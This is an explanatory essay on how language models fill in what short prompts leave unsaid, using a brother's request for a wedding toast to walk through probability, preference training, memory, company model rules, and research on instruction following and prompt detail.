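The same calculation works for a prompt that doesn't mention the father. Suppose half of all brothers want him in the toast and 40% of those ask for it, while 10% of the others ask to leave him out. The prompts that don't mention him then come from 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. Leaving him out of the prompt therefore lowers the chance that a brother wants him in the toast from 50% to 40%, which makes the omission only weak evidence.

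### From probabilities to one toast

If one minute is 87.5% likely and three minutes 12.5%, the reader still has to choose a length. Always choosing one minute is right 87.5% of the time, but people who want three minutes never get them. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities is right only 78% of the time (0.875² + 0.125²), but it gives people who want three minutes that length one time in eight. Averaging the two lengths, weighted by probability, gives 75 seconds, which neither group wants.

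The most likely meaning can be the wrong one to act on. If a toast that is too short is more than seven times as bad as one that is too long, three minutes is the better choice even though it is the less likely meaning. This is plausible because the brother can cut two minutes in a few seconds but would have to write two more himself.

Training on many requests and suitable answers moves a language model's next-token probabilities towards the ones a good guesser would use, without the model applying Bayes' rule to a list of meanings. When software samples tokens at the model's own probabilities, repeated requests for the same toast produce some that mention a father and some that don't. A single toast seldom mixes these readings, because each token depends on the earlier ones, which might include a line like "Dad would have loved this."

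A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Suppose a single token determined the length of the toast, and the two options had probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and then rescales them to add up to one, which raises the more likely option to 0.98. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the more likely option. The brother then sees the same guess every time, although the lower temperature has added no information about what he wants.

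### Where a model's expectations come from

A model forms its first expectations during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. It learns what wedding toasts usually contain from the examples in that collection. These are a skewed sample, because people post the toasts that went well and websites publish templates meant to fit any couple. They also rarely show what speakers decided to leave out, so a toast that tactfully avoids mentioning a first marriage looks just like a toast for someone marrying for the first time.

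After pretraining alone, a model might continue the brother's request with another request, as if both came from a list of writing exercises. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds with a toast. Developers then commonly have people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

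Someone rating a toast that a stranger requested for his sister has to imagine what the occasion calls for, and different raters imagine different things. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported using about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time.

The mathematics of a standard training method shows what can happen to raters in the minority. The developer gives each answer a score r, chosen so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(r/β) and scales the results to add up to one.

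Suppose the model originally mentions the father in half its toasts, and 60% of raters prefer a toast without him, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model leaves him out 98% of the time. Real training seldom reaches the ideal solution, and companies combine ratings with other methods, so the actual effect could be much smaller. But the method isn't designed to keep the 40% represented, because it rewards the answer with the higher score regardless of who disliked it.

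### The cost of being unusual

A model's defaults may suit one brother nine times in ten but suit another, who has unusual tastes or an unusual family, only six times in ten. On average, the first brother then has to correct 1.2 of the twelve choices and the second 4.8. Although both typed the same seven words, the second needs a much longer prompt to get an equally good toast.

Changing to another company's model may not help him. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. They also found that the models developers use to score answers matched human ratings less closely when the raters disagreed with one another, which is when an unusual user most needs the scores to be right.

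Raters seem to be part of the cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people rate familiar-sounding text more highly, so training on their ratings narrows what a model writes. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes asking the model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The brother could ask for five toasts with their probabilities, and one might mention his father.

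Similar answers aren't necessarily wrong. Many people who ask for a metaphor about time would be content with a river, and users who have no preference aren't individually worse off for getting the same answer as others. Neither study compared the answers with what a particular user wanted, so they show how narrow the defaults are but not how many people those defaults fail.

### What memory changes

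Memory gives the model a prior for this user instead of users in general. If stored notes show that the brother always cuts his speeches to a minute, the prior for a one-minute speech might rise from 70% to 95%, and the word "short" then raises the probability to 98%. A note that his father died two years ago adds more information, because the prompt contained nothing on the subject.

Memory can also make the guess worse. Suppose the notes include the name of the sister's husband, saved three years ago and now out of date. The model may put the wrong man's name in the toast, whereas without memory it would have left a blank. A note that the brother likes dry, sarcastic humour may be accurate for his work emails but a poor guide to a wedding. In both cases the model has more information but assigns a high probability to something false.

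The brother may not expect such mistakes, since he may have forgotten what he told the model months ago and can't tell which notes the software will include this time. Stored facts become common ground only when both the user and the model can rely on them, which is one reason to let users inspect and correct what a system has saved.

### The companies' written rules

Companies also write down how their models should interpret requests. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The reason given in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

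Someone other than the user fills some of the gaps. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If the brother is using a wedding planner's app whose developer has limited toasts to two minutes, the model doesn't have to guess the length when he leaves it out. A new subsection of the Model Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants.

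In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against two opposite errors in interpreting instructions. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI says the model may raise information or consequences the user has overlooked, but must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

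That works well when the user has asked for something definite. If the brother requests a joke about the first husband, the model can point out that it may hurt his sister, but it should not drop the joke without saying so. It helps less with the father, because the brother hasn't made a decision about him that the model could respect or override. For ambiguous requests, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should cover the different possibilities if it can and ask for clarification when needed. One toast can hardly both mention the father and leave him out, though the model could put a sentence about him in brackets.

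Under the rules on context in the same summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. These rules apply directly to the sarcastic-emails problem. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

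KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the Model Spec update, notes that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. With fewer written defaults, more depends on what the model can infer about the user. The report also quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

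Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and its guidance on interpreting requests is similar to OpenAI's. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also lists standards that users leave unstated and might not mention even if asked about their goals. Its example is a programmer who expects the answer in the language the project already uses. The brother's horror of jokes about the first husband is another unstated standard.

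Anthropic, like OpenAI, tells its model not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also advises the model, mainly for requests that might be harmful, to imagine everyone who could plausibly be sending a given message and choose the best policy for all of them. A model that applied this to the thousand brothers might leave the first marriage out of every toast, even if a fair number of brothers would enjoy an allusion, because including one would hurt the others much more than omitting it would disappoint those who'd enjoy it.

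### Tests of unstated meaning

Researchers have tested how well models infer what people leave unsaid, though mostly with models that are no longer the strongest. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots, each with an unstated purpose. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" implies a request for guidance, "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it" implies a request for an explanation, and "I feel so relieved today" calls mainly for acknowledgement. They had 51 people sort the messages into these three classes, then gave five models the same task.

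GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from choosing at random among three classes.

On the median message, 72% of people chose the most common class, and on the most divisive one only 43% did. GPT-4o's score of 87% therefore means that it was better at finding the most common reading than a typical person in the group was. That skill is useful, but it fails users who mean something unusual, and on the most divisive message more than half of the people disagreed with the "correct" answer. The test is also coarse, since choosing among three equally likely classes gives only 1.6 bits of information. Even after a model had correctly classified the brother's request, it could still mean many different things.

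In a further experiment, 84 people rated models' answers for relevance and quality on five-point scales. Answers scored higher on both when the researchers had given the model a short description of the message's class. The gains were clearest for requests for guidance (0.25 points for relevance and 0.40 for quality) and expressions of feeling (0.36 and 0.33). Because the researchers supplied the right class, the results show how much it helps a model to know someone's purpose, but they are little evidence of whether models can identify that purpose unaided. The researchers detected no difference between models in the size of the benefit, which may mean that even models able to name a purpose when asked don't always act on it.

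*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests language models on a harder problem, using 500 generated planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. In each, a simulated person has two to six goals, and a robot has been told only some of them. In one puzzle, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot has been told only about block 5. The person also has mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The language model is given the person's beliefs, the true situation, the goals the robot was told and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and must name all the person's goals.

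The model infers what the person wants mainly from the plan. The plan's actions would bring about everything the person wants, along with side effects they don't care about, and the model must tell the two apart. An assistant given the brother's schedule for the wedding day would similarly have to work out which of the results he wanted.

Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the models, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it included every hidden goal and no invented ones. By that standard, Qwen was right on 15% of the satellite puzzles, 56% of the planetary rover puzzles, and about a third of the 440 puzzles it finished overall. Gemma-4-26B did worse, at 8% to 32%. Qwen added goals that the person didn't have in a quarter of its answers to the blocks puzzles, but in only 5% of its answers to the rover puzzles. Slightly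 rewording the instructions cut the share of hidden goals Qwen found in the delivery puzzles from 66% to 48%.

As Sikes and Sreedharan expected, none of the models asked a question unless the instructions told them to. But the instructions asked directly for an answer, so this is only mild evidence about what models do in open conversation.

These scores probably understate how well models guess people's goals in ordinary life. The researchers varied the goals and removed some at random, so information about what people usually want didn't help. A model helping to plan a wedding, by contrast, can draw on a great deal of information about weddings. Some hidden goals may also have been impossible to infer, because a goal that is already satisfied at the start needs no action and may not affect the plan. The puzzles test only one part of filling in what a prompt leaves out, inferring someone's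 purpose from their plan, and mid-sized models with freely available weights did this unreliably. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither study measures the best models of late 2026.

### Friction in everyday use

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran Clio, a tool that uses a model to label each conversation and group similar ones, and gave them the totals.

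Most prompts were imprecise. On a scale from 1 (vague) to 6 (highly precise), the average score was 2.74 and the most common was 2, which means the prompt gave a general direction and some context but little precision. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once.

In the labels, 49.7% of conversations had friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal. In 18.8% of those conversations, the friction came from a request that left out something necessary. In another 42.0%, an incomplete request and the model's misreading of it compounded each other. Incomplete requests thus contributed to friction in about 61% of the conversations that had it, or 30% of all conversations. Most of the remaining friction came from the model alone, mainly from things it couldn't do (28.5%) and made-up facts (8.3%).

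Shao and colleagues count clarification loops as friction, so the 30% is not a rate of wrong guesses. A model that sensibly asks which sister is getting married could add to the total. The figure also misses users who take away a disappointing toast and fix it at home. The labels are uncertain too. The researchers checked each kind of label on ten conversations from another dataset. The labeling model at first agreed with them 56% of the time, and they revised its instructions until it agreed on all ten. They could not check the labels against the Claude conversations themselves. It is reasonable to conclude that incomplete requests often cause trouble in practice, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

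People also misunderstand each other when they are picturing different problems, even if the listener is intelligent and has relevant knowledge. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 online chats in which users of the Ubuntu operating system helped one another with technical problems. Friction often arose because the two people had different assumptions about the task or different levels of expertise.

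Much of the friction with Claude was resolved. Users took some active step in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The most common step was direct repair, such as supplying missing material or correcting the model, and 61.8% of the conversations with repairs ended productively. Rewording the same request tended to work less well, which makes sense if the problem was missing information, because new phrasing doesn't necessarily add any.

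People also wrote more precise prompts and had longer conversations when more was at stake. The precision score was 21% higher for tasks with serious legal, financial or public consequences than for trivial ones, and the average conversation was nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5.

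## What adding detail does

A model that guesses each of the toast's twelve choices correctly 90% of the time gets all twelve right only 28% of the time. If the brother states six of the choices, and the model follows each instruction 99% of the time, the chance of getting all twelve right rises to 50% (0.99⁶ × 0.9⁶). If he states all twelve, it rises to 89% (0.99¹²).

This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, so that a mistake about one doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. Guesses about people rarely work like that, because the mistakes are concentrated among users with unusual tastes. If all the mistakes fell on the same tenth of the brothers, the other 90% would get a toast that suited them completely without adding a word. If the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, every toast would contain at least one. So the 28% could be anything from 0 to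 90%. The 89% depends much less on independence, because when the model gets each choice wrong only once in a hundred times, the chance of a faultless toast is between 88% and 99% however the mistakes are distributed.

If the model gets each choice right or wrong independently of the others, stating a choice multiplies the chance of a faultless toast by the rate at which the model follows the instruction, divided by the rate at which it would have guessed right. For most of the twelve choices, that is 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. If the model has a 50% chance of guessing right about the father, "mention Dad" multiplies the chance of a faultless toast by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, about as much as seven ordinary details together. Asking for the toast in English gains nothing if the model would have written it in English anyway. A detail can also do harm if it makes the model less likely to follow the others.

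### Why writers leave detail out

The simplest reason the brother leaves out detail is effort, since a complete description can take more work than writing the toast himself. He also leaves out whatever seems obvious, but people are poor judges of what is obvious to someone else.

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers predicted about 50%, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers hear the melody in their heads while tapping and find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

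Written messages have a similar problem. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on how well people convey tone in writing. In one, students sent a partner a series of sincere and sarcastic statements, either by e-mail or as a voice recording. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. The partners did so about three quarters of the time by voice but only 56% of the time by e-mail, where guessing would have scored 50%. Two of the other experiments suggest that writers are overconfident because they find it hard to set aside their own perspective. They "hear" the tone they intend and have trouble imagining how the message reads without it.

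Familiarity may make people less careful. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) propose in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate, although people commonly believe they communicate better with friends than with strangers. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year might similarly overestimate how well they communicate with it.

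None of these experiments involved writing to a machine, and people might allow more for missing context when writing to a machine than to a friend. Still, the brother is in much the same position as the tappers. He knows that his father is dead, so the seven words make him think of a particular wedding without his father, and nothing on the screen reminds him that the model has only those words.

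### What developers forget to ask for

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a prompt leaves out requirements. It focused mainly on developers, who write one prompt and run it on many inputs from other people. The developer of a travel assistant might specify its tone and tell it not to handle payments, but not think to mention visas. If the model doesn't bring up visas without being told to, a traveller could be turned away at the border.

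The experiment covered three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Yang and colleagues took some requirements from existing prompts and had GPT-4o suggest others by predicting how the task could go wrong and looking for faults in smaller models' output. Three people then selected the requirements they considered important, leaving 20 for each task. Each test prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. A script or another AI model checked the outputs. On a sample, the AI checks agreed with human judgment 95.6% of the time.

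On average, the three models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. The largest drop was 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it gained almost nothing. In the other 58.9%, stating it gained roughly 38 points on average (22.6 divided by 0.589).

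The models were best at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, which they met unprompted in 70.7% of cases. They were worst at guessing conditional requirements, which matter only for some inputs, such as a warning about the weather at a destination. They met those in 22.9% of cases. Not mentioning a first marriage is a conditional requirement, because it matters only at the minority of weddings where one of the couple has been married before.

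Developers don't seem to know which requirements need stating. Of the requirements that came from existing prompts, the models met 65.2% without being told. Some of those instructions may have been written for older models that needed them, but they now mostly describe what the models do by default.

Some of them are still worth keeping, however, because models meet a requirement less consistently when they have to guess it. When the rest of the prompt changed, success on an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated ones. When one version of a model replaced another, success fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when nobody had asked for it.

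A developer who will use the same prompt with several successive models can keep a redundant instruction in case a later model needs it. The brother needs only one toast and will read it before the wedding, so he gains little from that precaution.

### How long a missing requirement can hide

Developers usually find missing requirements by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs that takes. An output reveals the omission only if the requirement is relevant to that input, the model violates it, and the developer notices. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance p that any one output reveals it. The chance that N outputs in a row all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the omission with probability s, a developer therefore needs

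N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), where p = P(relevant) × P(violated) × P(noticed)

In their example, the requirement matters for 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation. Then p is 0.1, and the developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding the omission. The number grows quickly for rarer problems. If the requirement matters for 5% of inputs, the model violates it one time in ten, and the developer notices half the violations, then p is 0.0025 and the developer has to read about 1,200 outputs for the same chance.

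The formula assumes that each output is an independent trial with the same odds. A developer who never thinks about visas will overlook the problem in the thousandth output just as in the first, so for real blind spots even 1,200 outputs may be too few. Choosing awkward inputs, such as a traveller who needs a visa, raises P(relevant) and can save most of the reading.

The brother's case is easier in one way, because he has only one input and every choice is relevant to it. He will immediately notice a joke about the first husband. An omission is harder to notice, and if the toast is charming, he might not realize it leaves out his father until he stands up to read it.

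### How many instructions a model can follow

Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o's accuracy per requirement fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. At 85%, GPT-4o breaks nearly three of the 19 requirements in an average output.

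A few of the failures came from conflicting instructions, such as when making a product description easy to skim clashed with other formatting requirements. But GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points in the longer prompts, even though Yang and colleagues saw no conflict there. They attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

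Yang and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same main figures, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. Newer models do better but still have limits.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay succeeded only if it broke none.

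| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

If the failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results would mean it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with ten rules, 98.6% with twenty and 96.5% with forty. The 99% in the toast calculation is therefore reasonable for a dozen simple instructions. A small drop in reliability per rule also causes a large drop in the share of essays that follow every rule. Presenting the rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference, though Gemini did much worse with two of these formats.

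When the rules are harder, models start failing with fewer of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on one to twelve constraints from a set of 36, again using a program to check the results. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

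Many of these constraints resemble word puzzles, such as writing about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, using no word longer than eight letters. As prompts included more constraints, models' success dropped most on those that require counting or tracking throughout the text. Avoiding one forbidden word was among the least affected. With eight or more constraints in the prompt, models kept 89% of the success they had with that one alone. Most of the brother's instructions are closer to this easy kind. "Mention Dad" takes one sentence, and "nothing about the first marriage" only requires leaving a topic out. A two-minute limit is harder, because the model has to keep track of the length while following the other instructions.

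Vasileva's results also bear on the independence assumption. For most pairs of constraints, failing one did little to predict whether a model would fail the other, and the average correlation was 0.067. The exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature of the text, such as sentence count, where one wrong count broke several rules at once. This supports multiplying the probabilities for stated instructions, at least roughly, but not for unstated wishes, where mistakes cluster because the wishes belong to the same person.

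The multiplication also has to use figures for one model at a time. Given eight constraints, the 15 models together satisfied 40.7% of them and met all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising 0.407 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. The actual rate is so much higher at least partly because the pooled results mix strong and weak models, and the strong ones produce most of the successes.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tries to put a single number on how many instructions a model can follow. Each instruction tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the instructions are equally hard and none conflict. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, that number fell by half.

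Kutomanov's review cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which an AI judge rated models as following all ten instructions 65.7% of the time, while a program that checked the same instructions put the figure at 21.3%. Yang and colleagues' 85.0% may also be somewhat high, though an error that large is unlikely because they compared their judges with people.

According to the same review, Mittal found in 2026 that models also follow instructions about form less well when the task is demanding. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of an answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. In many cases, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. If the brother cares most about the closing line, it may help to mention it last.

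### Spelling out a vague question

These experiments used requirements that researchers had written or selected, whereas *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used 653 real questions posted with photographs on Korean online forums. Many were as brief as "How do I remove this?" GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to make its meaning explicit, drawing on the photograph and using web searches to check names, and three people reviewed the results. The rewritten version of "How do I remove this?" asked how to take out the metal fitting left in a ceiling after detaching a white hook.

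The rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%. GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, more than doubled its score, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web on the original questions raised its score by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points from rewriting, probably because search is of limited use when the model hasn't identified what to search for.

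Much of the detail that the rewriting added was already in the photograph, so these gains don't measure the gap between what the users wrote and what they meant. A user who attaches a picture of a ceiling fitting has already shown which fitting they mean. GPT-5.1 could usually work out the meaning from the same material, with some help from the web and the reviewers. The rewriting mostly saved the answering model some of the work of interpreting the request, and recovered little that the user had left out altogether. The small model gained most because it was worst at interpreting requests itself.

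The gains for ordinary questions are probably smaller, because Choi and colleagues had removed the questions that older models answered easily, which were 87.6% of those remaining at that stage. Some rewrites also included information that the model would otherwise have had to work out. For example, one forum user asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in a picture, and the rewritten question included the names of the video game and the quest where they appear.

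Despite these objections, replacing "this" with the name of the thing still helps, especially with a cheap or small model, and takes only a few words. But the writer has to know the name, and often the name is what they are asking for. Another user in the collection asked what worm-like creature they had seen in the sea off Jeju Island. It was a snail, which the user could not have told the model however carefully they worded the question.

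### What people change when they see the result

People add detail when they see from a result what they left out. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied 169,620 prompts that people wrote for the image generator Midjourney in early 2023. They grouped the prompts into threads, each containing one person's attempts at one picture. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer and their sentences more complex over successive attempts. One user first asked for a boy, and later for a young man of 18 typing on a laptop.

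Midjourney users can enlarge a picture they like, which is a rough sign of satisfaction. The prompts for enlarged pictures averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the others. The difference is reliable but small, and it doesn't show that longer prompts made the pictures better. People who put more effort into a prompt may just be more attached to the result.

Some of the added words described nothing. Users increasingly wrote what Don-Yehiya and colleagues call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which circulate because they are supposed to make pictures more attractive. They also repeated themselves more. Users seem to have been learning both what they had forgotten to mention and which phrases the model responds to. Magic words barely describe the picture the user has in mind, but they may still correct a default if the model would otherwise produce a mediocre picture.

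Longer prompts weren't always better. In threads that started with a long prompt, later prompts tended to get shorter, and in threads that started with a short one, they tended to get longer, until both reached a similar length. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the threads by whether their prompts grew or shrank, since an unusually short first prompt has more room to grow. Even so, some users evidently decided they had written too much.

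Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, removed the uncertainty about what people wanted by giving each of 1,893 participants a picture to reproduce by writing prompts. Each participant had at least ten tries, and those who came closest earned a bonus. Some used the image generator DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. A neural network measured how closely each result resembled the target.

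Participants using DALL-E 3 got about a fifth of a standard deviation closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. To measure how much the prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran them again on the other model. DALL-E 3 produced better images from the DALL-E 2 users' prompts, which accounted for 51% of the total gain. The rest came from the better prompts people wrote when using DALL-E 3.

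In the reverse swap, DALL-E 2 drew the prompts written for DALL-E 3. The pictures were not detectably closer to the target than those from DALL-E 2 users' own prompts. The older model couldn't use the extra description. A more detailed prompt conveys more of what the user means, but the user benefits only if the model can act on the detail.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites every prompt before the image model receives it, usually adding detail. The participants didn't know about this. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture the participants were describing, so the details it added were guesses, and some of its rewrites changed what the participant had asked for.

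Reproducing a picture is an extreme task, because only one result is right and the user can see it throughout. GPT-4's additions might be welcome to someone who wants any attractive picture of a harbour. But *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) also found no general benefit from such additions in text tasks. Software expanded one-sentence requests into specifications of about a thousand words. On a five-point scale for how well the output matched the user's goal, the average score rose from 4.34 to 4.49 in Chinese, but fell from 4.49 to 4.23 in English and from 4.64 to 4.39 in Japanese. The comparison is weak, because an AI judge scored outputs from the long specifications against those specifications, and outputs from the short requests against its guess at what a user would want. Even so, software's assumptions clearly can't replace information from the person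 who wants the result.

### Which details are worth adding

The most valuable details are those the model would otherwise get wrong. These are most likely to be facts about the writer's own life, such as the father's death or the childhood story that will make the bride laugh, followed by preferences that differ from most people's. A brother who wants a solemn toast has more reason to mention the tone than one who wants the usual mix of jokes and affection. A writer can find out what the model assumes by sending the short prompt first and reading the response, and questions from the model can reveal more.

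The first details to cut are those the model would follow without being told. Yang and colleagues built a program that searched for the subset of their 20 requirements that worked best in a prompt. It scored each version on all 20, including those left out. For product descriptions written by Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2% while the prompt shrank by half. On the other two tasks, accuracy rose by only 1.9 and 0.7 points, but the prompts were still more than 40% shorter.

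An OpenAI tool for improving prompts made the prompt for travel advice four times as long, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.8%. The tool didn't test its changes on any outputs.

A model can follow detailed instructions faithfully to little effect, as a study of instruction files for coding agents found. Many software projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells an AI agent about the code and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents followed these files well, and did more testing and exploring as a result, but did not solve significantly more of the benchmark tasks. Presumably the agents could already find most of what they needed in the code. The files may still save effort. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which the files helped agents from OpenAI's Codex family use less time and fewer tokens.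 A team that wants its own naming conventions followed also has to write them down somewhere, and benchmarks may not measure that benefit because they mostly check whether the code works.

Conflicting details leave the model to choose which one to drop. A two-minute toast runs to about 260 words. If the brother also asks for three childhood stories, a tribute to his father, a welcome to the groom's parents and a blessing in Portuguese, they won't all fit. Vasileva tested impossible combinations, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone", and found that models were consistent about which rule they broke. They tended to include the required word and break the ban. The brother may have different priorities, so "cut a story if it runs long" could be the most useful line in his prompt.

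Wagner and colleagues point out that saying more than is strictly necessary, which they call overspecification, can protect a message against errors. In "Keep it to two minutes, and I do mean two", the repetition adds no new requirement, but it makes clear that the limit isn't approximate.

Irrelevant details, however, give a model more to guess, because it can't be sure they are irrelevant. If the brother mentions offhand that the caterers have been difficult, he may only be venting, but the model has to decide whether he wants a joke about it.

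## When a full description costs more than doing the work directly

A two-minute toast runs to about 260 words, and the brother could settle all twelve choices on his list in 33, so describing the toast saves him work. But if he already has one particular toast in his head and wants exactly that one, he could describe it to the model sentence by sentence, and the description would soon be longer than the toast. Writing the toast himself would be quicker. Somewhere between these two cases, describing the work becomes more work than doing it, and programmers have argued for almost fifty years about where.

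### Dijkstra's case for formal languages

In the 1970s some people hoped to instruct machines in ordinary English or Dutch instead of a programming language. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against the idea in a 1978 essay, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Supporters of the idea blamed the difficulty of programming on formal languages, which have fixed rules of form and meaning, and wanted the machine to do more of the work. Dijkstra replied that the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across the interface is work too. A badly chosen interface can therefore leave both the person and the machine with more to do. He preferred "narrow interfaces", which let few kinds of message through and give each a definite meaning.

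Dijkstra's evidence was the history of mathematics. He thought it had stalled among the Greeks because they worked in words and pictures, and took off once Europeans such as Descartes and Leibniz had designed good symbols. This history is very rough, since Greek geometry got a long way with words and pictures, but the advantage of symbols is easy to see. "A number whose square is ten more than three times the number" is a clear description, but a school pupil who writes it as x² = 3x + 10 can rearrange it to (x − 5)(x + 2) = 0 and read off the answers, 5 and −2. A few simple rules cover every step, so a wrong step is easy to catch. Dijkstra complained that people using ordinary language find it easy to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

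### The ladder of specification

Dijkstra did not explain how to tell which tasks are exact enough to need a formal language. Wagner and colleagues try to do so in a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

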